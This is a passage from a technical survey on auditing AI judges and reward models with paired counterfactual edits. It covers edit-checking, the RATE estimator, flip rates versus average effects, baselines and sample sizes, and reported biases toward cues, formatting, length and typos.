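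| Checker | Wrongly approved, only the planted change | Wrongly approved, rest reworded | Same rewrites, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

DeepSeek approved one passage despite detecting the change, which it described as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Without further instructions, it seems to have taken preserving the meaning to mean preserving the gist. The checklist required the models to examine every qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist was the same.

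Gemma, which had written the rewrites, was also the most lenient checker. Bias toward its own prose can't fully explain this, because it also approved 34 passages in which it had rewritten nothing. The checklist takes little effort and is worth using, but Kaliutau did not test how many faithful paraphrases it would reject. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was a heading.

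### Small edits and successful edits

A smaller edit leaves less room for off-target changes, but a very small edit may not flip the label. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) studied this trade-off with a method called iFlip. A language model edits a text to change a classifier's prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the model receives feedback and tries again, stopping as soon as an edit succeeds.

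Compared with three earlier methods, iFlip raised the success rate by 78.8% on average and lowered the similarity between original and edited text by 4.95%. Similarity fell much more in some cases. When Qwen3-32B edited news stories, a simple prompt changed 16.4% of the predictions with an average similarity of 0.864, while the most successful version of iFlip changed 97.5% with an average similarity of 0.465. Stopping early helped because further rounds sometimes undid an edit that had already worked.

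The earlier methods sometimes failed by changing only some of the mentions of a person or thing. The same could happen in the mountain debate if an edit changes the question to which summit is highest above sea level but leaves side A saying "the question is which summit lies farthest from the centre". The judge could then answer either question, which would make its verdict hard to interpret.

iFlip counts an edit as successful when a classifier changes its prediction, even if the correct label hasn't changed. An auditor shouldn't use the judge under test to decide when to stop editing in this way. If the editor kept revising each debate until the judge changed its verdict, every finished pair would show a change, and the judge would look perfectly sensitive. The editor should instead stop when an independent reader thinks the correct verdict has changed.

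### When the editor has to guess

Even a careful editor can produce the wrong counterfactual if the text doesn't reveal what caused it. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, show this with product reviews. The label is whether a review is helpful, and the attribute that shouldn't matter is whether the reviewer likes the product. Half of the reviewers like it, and one in ten is sarcastic. The tone of a review depends on both facts:

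| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward (90%) | positive | negative |
| Sarcastic (10%) | neutral | positive |

Suppose an editor has to rewrite a positive review as if the reviewer had felt the opposite. Nine out of ten positive reviews come from straightforward people who like the product, so the editor assumes this one does too and writes a negative version. But a sarcastic person who disliked the product could have written the same positive review, and would have written a neutral one if they had liked it. The editor never produces that neutral version, so a classifier trained on the pair learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but may still treat neutral ones differently.

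This example omits a pair. Only sarcastic people who like the product write neutral reviews, so an editor given a neutral review would correctly turn it into a positive one. The missing pair appears if the training data include neutral reviews and the editor edits those too.

The proof by Mouli and colleagues uses a numerical example that avoids this problem. In terms of debates, suppose that the confidence of a text depends on the debater's temperament and on an instruction, which is equally likely to ask for plain or confident writing:

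| Debater | Share of debaters | Told to write plainly | Told to write confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 40% | −3 | −1 |
| Average | 20% | −1 | 1 |
| Brash | 40% | 1 | 3 |

A text that scores 1 is twice as likely to come from a brash debater told to write plainly as from an average debater told to write confidently, so the editor assumes a brash debater and writes a version that scores 3. By the same reasoning, the editor rewrites a text that scores −1 into one that scores −3. A text that scores 3 or −3 has only one possible origin, and editing it produces the same two pairs, so no pair joins −1 to 1.

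A judge could then accept every text that scores above zero and reject the rest. Its verdict would be the same for both texts in every pair, so an audit based on these pairs would find a flip rate of zero. Yet the instruction would determine the verdict for all average debaters, who make up a fifth of the total.

Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors all the likely contexts instead of letting them guess the most likely one. A developer who runs the debates can record what each debater was told and give that record to the editors. The problem is also much smaller if the attribute is the wording itself. An editor replacing "probably" with "beyond question" can see both the old value and the new one, and doesn't need to know who wrote the sentence or why.

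### A checklist for edited pairs

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The substance is unchanged (label-preserving edits) | A reader finds a fact, figure or qualification in only one version |
| The attribute has changed | Readers can't tell which version is the confident one |
| The correct verdict is the intended one | Readers who don't know which version is the original choose a different verdict or disagree widely |
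| The edit is complete | Part of the text still answers the old question |
| The edit is minimal | A word-by-word comparison shows changes in sentences the editor had no reason to touch |
| The checker is reliable | It approves planted errors or rejects a text with only a new heading |
| The filter hasn't skewed the sample | The discarded pairs are longer, harder or on different topics than the rest |
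| The editor didn't have to guess | Editors given different plausible backgrounds for the same text write different versions |

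## Measuring sensitivity when the edits are imperfect

Edits that pass every check can still change more than the intended attribute. An auditor can correct averages for some of these off-target changes, but not individual verdicts, so it matters which of the two the audit reports.

### What an audit can report

Suppose an auditor has four debates, each with a plain version and a confident version that differ only in tone. The judge scores side B, and B wins if the score is above 0.5.

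| Debate | Original tone | Score when plain | Score when confident | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | flips |
| 2 | plain | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | stays |
| 3 | confident | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | flips |
| 4 | confident | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | stays |

The auditor could summarize these results in five ways:

- The average treatment effect (ATE), which is the mean of the differences, is 0.
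- The average effect on the treated (ATT), which is the mean over debates where side B originally wrote confidently, is −0.15.
- The average effect on the untreated (ATU), which is the mean over debates where side B originally wrote plainly, is +0.15.
- The mean absolute shift, which ignores the signs, is 0.15.
- The flip rate is 50%.

Only the mean absolute shift measures invariance directly. It is zero exactly when the two scores agree with probability one. A flip rate of zero is a weaker condition, because it requires only that both scores fall on the same side of one threshold. The ATE, ATT and ATU measure average bias. If any of them is nonzero, the judge isn't invariant, but all three can be zero while individual scores change, as with the exclusive-or judge.

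The averages are still useful. If a developer's debaters mostly write plainly, the ATU is how much they would gain on average by learning to sound confident.

A low flip rate can hide a consistent bias in the scores. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Yet the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, because the log-odds were usually too far from zero for a shift of that size to matter. This bias hardly matters for a judge that only picks winners, but it could matter a great deal in a reward model, because training can exploit any consistent difference in scores.

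*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a sixth measure, the skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the attribute. It is easy to compare with human preferences on the same pairs, but opposite effects can cancel out here too. In the four debates above, the skew rate is 50%, the rate expected from a judge with no preference about tone.

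### Comparing texts nobody edited

It would be cheaper to skip the editing and compare the judge's average score for confident texts with its average score for plain ones. But that difference is the sum of two terms:

E[f(X) | confident] − E[f(X) | plain] = ATT + ( E[f(X(plain)) | confident] − E[f(X(plain)) | plain] )

The term in brackets compares what the two groups of texts would have scored if all had been plain. In the 1,000 recorded debates described earlier, this term made up the entire 24-point gap.

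A statistical model of the rest of the text can remove some of the unwanted term. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) takes this approach and adds measures of how sensitive the estimate is to anything the model leaves out. The paper assumes that the text itself contains all the confounding.

### Rewriting twice

Editing removes the unwanted term but adds the editor's own errors. Reber and colleagues designed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to cancel these errors by rewriting each text twice:

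1. Record whether the original text has the attribute.
2. Have a language model rewrite the text to the opposite value of the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it. The original text's score plays no part.
5. Average these differences over the texts that originally had the attribute to estimate the ATT, over those that lacked it to estimate the ATU, and over all of them to estimate the ATE.

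Reber and colleagues illustrate the problem with an attribute that no reward model should care about, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. When they asked GPT-4o to change the opening, it also corrected the spelling:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | yes | yes | −7.6 |
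| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if opening with a vowel lowered the reward. The effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 when we compare the two rewrites, because neither has typos.

A single rewrite doesn't always distort the ATE. If the other reviews had just as many typos, correcting them would give an apparent effect of +2.0 for those reviews. The two errors would then cancel in the ATE if the groups were the same size, although the ATT and ATU would still be wrong.

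Changes of substance can cancel in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, a user had mentioned Task Rabbit and the original response asked what that meant. When told to make the response more positive, GPT-4o explained what the service does, and it kept the explanation when told to make the response negative again. The original scored 0.077, the positive rewrite 0.108 and the negative rewrite 0.094. The measured effect of positive sentiment would be 0.031 points if the positive rewrite were compared with the original, but it is only 0.014 when the two rewrites are compared. RATE compares the two rewrites, so an error introduced in the first and kept in the second is present in both texts.

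### The two assumptions

RATE's first assumption is that off-target changes come from the same distribution in both directions of rewriting. The rewriter may correct typos, as long as it does so equally often when making a text confident and when making it plain.

The second assumption is that the reward is a sum:

R = R₁(prompt, attribute, features the rewriter never changes) + R₂(prompt, features the rewriter may change)

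Correcting a typo must therefore add the same amount to the score of a confident text as to that of a plain one.

Reber and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that under these assumptions RATE estimates the ATE, ATT and ATU without bias, provided that the reward is bounded and the texts are an independent sample that includes both values of the attribute. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many texts. In the proof, the first assumption makes the expected value of R₂ the same for both rewrites, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. This leaves the difference in R₁, which by the second assumption is the effect of the attribute on the original text.

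The first assumption can easily fail for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on some pairs where the longer answer had added filler and others where the shorter answer had lost real content, so lengthening a text isn't always the reverse of shortening one. Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on length but rises by one point for a worked example. The rewriter adds an example when asked to lengthen a short answer, then deletes the example when asked to shorten the answer again. The longer rewrite scores 1 and the shorter one scores 0, so RATE's estimate of the effect of length is one point when the true effect is zero.

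Gradual drift is another threat. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models and found that properties such as toxicity and length tended towards particular levels. If a text is still drifting at the second rewrite, the two versions differ in more than the attribute. Because the drift always affects the second rewrite more, it pushes the ATT and ATU in opposite directions and may cancel in the ATE.

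The second assumption fails if the judge reacts to the attribute differently in rewritten prose than in the original. Suppose a judge takes a point off for a confident tone, but only in texts with spelling mistakes. If the first rewrite corrects the spelling, neither rewrite has mistakes and RATE finds no effect, even if every original text has them.

Kaliutau's results give some evidence of such interactions, since the checkers missed more planted errors when the rest of the passage was also reworded. Rewording never made a checker reject a passage it had approved when the planted error was the only change. A judge that also misses more errors in reworded passages may react less to an edit in rewritten text than to the same edit in the original.

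Reber and colleagues say that their assumptions are sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate at all. Whether the assumptions hold closely enough for a given attribute is an empirical question.

### Tests of RATE

Reber and colleagues ran three tests in which they controlled how strongly the attribute correlated with something else. In the first, they took reviews that started with a vowel and misspelled a growing share of their words. The simple comparison of unedited texts and the single-rewrite estimate both showed an increasingly negative effect of the vowel. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero, which is almost certainly correct.

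For the second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be about zero. They resampled film reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the estimate from the simple comparison rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but became more negative, and the RATE estimate barely changed.

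The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, as helpfulness and complexity became more strongly correlated in the sample. The true effect is unknown, but it should be positive and shouldn't depend on the sample. The simple estimate grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant.

These are good tests of whether the composition of the sample distorts the estimate. But a stable estimate could still contain an error that depends on the direction of rewriting. The rewriter that adds and deletes worked examples would produce the same wrong estimate at every level of correlation. The first two tests are stronger because the right answer was known, but they cover only one simple attribute and one classifier.

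On several leading reward models of 2024, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct suspected biases in another, FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

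Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from the simple comparison. That seems plausible, though the conclusion depends on what GPT-4o added when told to lengthen an answer.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 in total, so cost is not an obstacle. But the attribute has to make sense for every text. When GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse that sentiment, it ended up with a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

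### Why RATE does not certify invariance

RATE estimates average effects, which can be small because opposite effects cancel. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, judges decided whether each of 3,822 responses favoured one of two people or neither. After the researchers added typos to about 30% of the words, GPT-5.4 changed 30 verdicts from "neither" to one of the people and 24 the other way. The net change was six verdicts, or 0.16%, but the flip rate was 1.7%. When they combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, the figures were 28 and 38, a net change of ten verdicts towards "neither". Some of these flips may have been chance variation in GPT-5.4's answers.

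Taking absolute values of RATE's differences doesn't solve the problem, because rewriting errors cancel only when they keep their signs. Suppose a reward model is invariant to tone, but each rewrite randomly raises or lowers the score by 0.5 through off-target changes. The two rewrites of a text then have equal scores half the time and differ by one point the other half. The average difference is correctly zero, but the mean absolute difference is 0.5.

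Squared differences have the same weakness. *VoirDire* (2026) uses them to find the directions in which irrelevant attributes move a set of judges, and proves that imperfect rewrites add an error term. This error distorts the result by an amount at most proportional to its size relative to the weakest real signal. Rewrites can therefore be imperfect, as long as their errors are small compared with the effect of the attribute.

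To measure invariance in individual cases, an auditor therefore needs edits with few off-target changes. It may also help to rewrite each text several times independently in each tone and average the scores for each tone before comparing them. Averaging reduces random errors but does not remove errors that always accompany one tone.

### Judging the same text twice

Some flips have nothing to do with the edit. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the question's majority verdict. The rate varied widely across questions, with a median of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and a maximum of 56%. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality and randomized their order, so close calls and position effects probably contributed.

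Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), 0.13% of verdicts from a Claude Haiku model and 5 to 10% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between repeated runs at zero temperature. An auditor therefore has to measure the baseline for each judge on the same debates used in the audit.

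Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice and every edited prompt once. Like Weng and colleagues, they subtracted the rate of changes on repetition from the rate of changes after an edit. They call the difference the excess.

Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Judged by flip rates alone, the typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model used as an ordinary judge in eight of eleven tests, but it was more robust in only three when judged by the excess over chance flips. The decision models had looked better mainly because they rarely changed a verdict by chance.

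Lukassen and colleagues tested whether an excess could be due to chance by treating an edit with no effect as another repetition. They shuffled the "repeat" and "edited" labels on each item's answers 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced an excess as large as the real one. They called a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lay entirely above 5 percentage points. One decision model, Solar, changed about a tenth of its verdicts on repeated prompts from one dataset, and its intervals were so wide that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive.

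Subtracting the baseline underestimates the effect of the edit, because a chance flip can undo a real one. Suppose random error reverses 10% of a judge's verdicts. Two verdicts on the same text will then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If an edit also reverses the judge's underlying verdict in 10% of debates, the edited and original verdicts will differ in 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 24.4% of them. The excess is 6.4 points instead of 10. If the errors are independent and equally likely for every verdict, dividing the excess by 1 − 2r, where r is the rate of disagreement on repetition, gives the correct 10% (0.064 / 0.64 = 0.10).

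### Comparing with a harmless paraphrase

A judge that seems to react to tone may be reacting to any change of wording. Yang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions and found that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. In a separate test on medical triage, the flip rate for one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens the paraphrase changed rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a three-word tone edit with a paraphrase of the whole argument would therefore make the edit look more harmless than it is.

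Yang and colleagues also tested four kinds of edit on three triage questions and two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those effects were indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 effects to 2.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, took a similar precaution when they gave judges extra information about research proposals. They used irrelevant information in the same form as a placebo control, and report that they would have overclaimed three effects without such controls.

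The right baseline depends on the question. To find out whether an edit changes verdicts at all, the auditor should compare it with rerunning the judge on the same text. The paraphrase baseline shows whether tone matters more than wording in general. A judge that changes 14% of its verdicts after a harmless paraphrase isn't invariant to wording, and a debater could exploit that by trying many phrasings.

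### Both orders

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position, which can hide an effect of tone. Suppose a judge gives 2 extra points to whichever side speaks first and 1 extra point for a confident tone, and that side B's case is better by 1.5 points. If side B speaks first, it wins whether its tone is plain or confident. If it speaks second, it loses by half a point in a plain tone and wins by half a point in a confident one. An audit that always put side B first would therefore miss the effect of tone on the verdict.

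The auditor should therefore present each version in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge gives probabilities, averaging them across the two orders removes the position bias, because each side occupies each position once. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed the decision models' accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

If the judge gives only verdicts, the auditor needs a rule for combining them and should choose it before seeing the results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that the default judge of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, disagreed with itself on 21.2% of prompts when nothing had changed. The figure fell to 19.3% under a different rule for cases where the judge called a tie with the answers in one order and slightly preferred one of them in the other order.

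The result also depends on which answer the auditor edits. A judge that penalizes citations will seem more accurate if the auditor adds them only to the worse answer, so Lukassen and colleagues added them to the better answer as well.

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when it judges the same debate again and 10% when the debate has been edited, and the two kinds of change are unrelated. The 95% interval for the difference between these rates runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points with 300 independent debates, and from about 3 to 7 with 1,000.

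Many test sets contain far fewer independent cases than texts. The 3,822 responses in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* come from only 42 questions, each combined with 91 pairs of names. If flips on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error is √(1 + 90 × 0.1) ≈ 3.2 times the one calculated as if the responses were independent, so the 3,822 responses carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites a factor of more than three for repeated sampling of the same items.

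An auditor can allow for this with a clustered bootstrap. A program draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each question together, then recalculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* used a simpler check and counted each question once. With the combined noise, the weakest judge moved from "neither" to one of the two people more often than the reverse on 41 of the 42 questions, with one tie, so a few odd questions can't explain the result.

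Finding no flips only puts an upper limit on the flip rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so zero flips is still compatible with a rate of nearly 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent pairs without a flip.

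The limit is much weaker if the pairs aren't independent. Suppose the 300 pairs are 30 versions of each of ten debates, and the versions of a debate either all flip or all stay the same. The auditor then has only ten independent observations, and seeing no flips is compatible with a flip rate of up to 26%.

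## What paired-edit audits of AI judges have found

Several teams ran paired-edit audits of AI judges in 2026, and all found judges that reacted to edits that shouldn't matter, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The judges they tested were older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Notes and labels around an unchanged text

Most of the edits in *Inside the Unfair Judge* only add a note to an unchanged answer. By the paper's definition, a judge is unbiased if an edit T that preserves an answer's content and logic leaves the average score unchanged:

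E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where x is a question with its answer and s is the judge's score from 1 to 10. This condition concerns only the average, so it is weaker than counterfactual invariance.

In one audit, researchers took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and edited each answer separately with a favourable and an unfavourable version of seven cues, which produced 63,000 edited answers. One cue was a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or, in the unfavourable version, that 87% had found it unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers.

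Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding two cues that backfired. On Llama-3.1-8B, the note about satisfied reviewers lowered scores by about 0.46 points, while the note about dissatisfied ones lowered them by 1.56. Among the favourable cues, only a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer clearly helped, adding about 0.78 points. In a debate, a judge like this could reward a side more for criticising its opponent than for praising itself.

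Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, varied labels instead of notes. A language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was really better. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared the two under several conditions:

- with no labels
- with one summary labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program
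- with those labels swapped
- with a badge that looked credible but carried no information
- with swapped labels that the researchers corrected after the verdict

Under an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, though some of these changes may be a reaction to being asked again. The original labels moved verdicts in the expected direction, but the swapped labels produced almost no movement the other way, even though the summaries were equally good. This result also doesn't fit a judge that simply follows labels.

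Tapwal and colleagues also edited the summaries themselves. Making one summary sound more assertive shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The effect grew to 8 to 14 points when they prompted the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It shrank to 0 to 2 points when the judge had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes.

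The locked notes seem useful as a precaution, but they also led the judges to call 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries, so only pairs in which one summary is clearly better can show whether a judge is recognizing equivalence or calling everything a tie.

### Explanations that follow the label

A judge's explanation can depend on an irrelevant cue even when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal and colleagues therefore require both to be invariant. For the explanation, the condition is

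E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

where e is the explanation, φ is any measurable property of it, X is the fixed text and C is the cue.

Researchers checked whether, when swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanation now resembled a description of the side the label favoured. It did in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in at most 10% for the other three judges. A meaningless badge affected Mistral and Llama about as much as the labels did. Explanations could therefore mislead a developer about why a judge decided as it did, even if the verdicts pass an audit.

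The paper also reports that explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. This is hard to interpret because, by the stated formula, it implies a cosine similarity of −0.50 to −0.62 between the two explanations (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and negative values are unusual for two texts about the same summaries. The paper gives no confidence intervals for any of its results.

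### Finding the bias in a judge's activations

With open models, researchers can also look for bias in a judge's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads. *Inside the Unfair Judge* did this for three open models in four steps:

1. Select pairs in which a cue clearly changed the score.
2. Record the activations for the original and the edited answer, and summarize the differences as a single direction v.
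3. Add a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, h′ = h + αv, while the judge reads an unedited answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of v while the judge reads an edited answer.

Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue lowered the scores of unedited answers about as much as the cue itself did. Subtracting it returned the scores of edited answers nearly to their original level. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had roughly half the effect of the matching one, so the cues seem to share part of a mechanism. These interventions show that the direction is enough to bias scores, but not that the cue normally works through it.

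The directions also helped predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. Given one answer whose score dropped and one whose score didn't, a simple linear detector ranked them correctly 82% of the time on three benchmarks held out from its training. A language model that read only the text did so 63% of the time. Detecting whether an unfavourable cue was present was much easier, at about 97%. Activations can reveal a cue that has no effect on the score, so a change in them doesn't prove bias.

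### Formatting, position and length

*Judging the Judges* shows how easily an audit's design can produce a false result. Its first test of style used 50 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. The markdown answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have seemed to favour markdown.

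The fix was to add a mirrored copy of each pair with the markdown answer second. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. If formatting contributes s, first position contributes p, and the two effects simply add up, the score is s + p on the original pairs, which put markdown first, and s − p on the mirrored pairs, so the average is s. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would imply a formatting effect of 0.7 and a position effect of 0.1.

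After the repair, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. A separate test with two identical answers found position effects of at most 0.04, so the original flaw probably had little effect on the results.

A similar mistake about length mattered more. The original analysis identified the longer answer by its position, but in 16 of 50 pairs the longer answer was in the other position. The paper still lists the claim that all five judges preferred concise answers. When the actual lengths are used, Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and only Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12).

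Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable. It was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where structure can help a reader, and weakest for creative writing. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. This suggests the judges overvalue markdown, but the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

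### Typos that push verdicts one way

Random damage to a text might be expected to cause errors in both directions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* found that in weaker judges the errors went mostly one way. With typos in about 30% of the words, the judges' verdicts on whether a response favoured one of two people or neither changed as follows:

| Judge | All changed verdicts | "Neither" to a person | A person to "neither" |
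|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

The remaining changes were from one person to the other. If someone used the Llama judge to measure how often responses take sides, typos alone would raise the result by about 6 percentage points, and collecting more responses wouldn't remove this error.

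The paper's explanation is that a judge must understand the whole response to answer "neither", while a legible fragment is enough to suggest one of the people. That is plausible but untested. The typos also garbled people's names, so a weak judge may have matched a damaged name to the wrong person. The damaged responses probably kept their meaning, since GPT-5.4 and Gemma gave the same verdict on more than 98% of them.

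### When the substance changes

A judge can pass all of these tests by ignoring the text, so an audit also has to change the substance. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote the criteria for a good answer. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each answer separately:

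| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only the satisfying answer | 186 | 37.7% |
| Passed only the violating answer | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Passed neither | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so its verdicts depended only weakly on the answers' substance.

In another test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as it should for only 16.8% of answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers by a Llama model. Most of the other answers failed both versions of the criterion. Some of these double failures may be correct, since an answer that mentions no dose, for example, fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose". Small models wrote the edited criteria and answers. The researchers inspected them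 by hand, but bad edits may still explain some of the apparent insensitivity.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges on more specific changes. GPT-4o wrote a correct and a flawed answer to each of 2,092 questions. The flaw was an invented fact, a reversal of logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Most of the seven judges chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time for most kinds of flaw, so the researchers also built harder sets.

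On a hard set of 139 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 76.3%, but it was right on only 36.7% of the pairs with a missing qualification. Since guessing would give 50%, it seems to have preferred the answer without the qualification. Llama-3.3-70B did better on these pairs, at 56.7%, despite a lower overall accuracy. With only 30 such pairs, the ranking is uncertain. But the weakness would matter in the mountain debate, where dropping "above sea level" made side B's argument more misleading.

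Li and colleagues count a judge as robust on a pair only if its verdicts on both versions are correct. A judge that gives the same verdict on both versions of every pair, but is right on only 60% of them, is perfectly invariant and scores 60%. This measure suits someone choosing a judge, but it mixes invariance with accuracy. When there are two possible verdicts and the edit preserves the correct one, the flip rate can be recovered:

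flip rate = 2 × (average accuracy − share of pairs with both verdicts correct).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in both orders on 71.2% of the 139 pairs, which implies that reversing the order changed 2 × (76.3 − 71.2) = 10.2% of its verdicts. The same calculation gives 24.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Do the edits or the judges explain the differences?

Some of the apparent disagreements come from different measures. *Judging the Judges* concludes that position bias is now negligible, while the figures of Li and colleagues imply that reversing the order of the answers changes 10% to 25% of verdicts on hard pairs. Both can be right, because the small effect in *Judging the Judges* is a net preference between identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. A judge with no average preference for either position may still change its verdict on a hard pair when the order is reversed.

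In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, adding citations to an answer changed Llama-3.1-8B's average score by only about 0.02 points, but it raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. In data that *VoirDire* uses, adding references changed a panel of judges' average score by 0.325 points, ignoring whether the score rose or fell.

The measured preference for longer answers also depends on the size of the edit and on whether the judge scores answers alone or compares them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* added a few phrases and scored each answer alone, and the Llama judge gave the longer version about 0.16 more points out of 10. *Judging the Judges* compared answers side by side, with the longer ones nearly three times as long, and found a much stronger preference for length. In a direct comparison, even a tiny difference in score can decide every close verdict.

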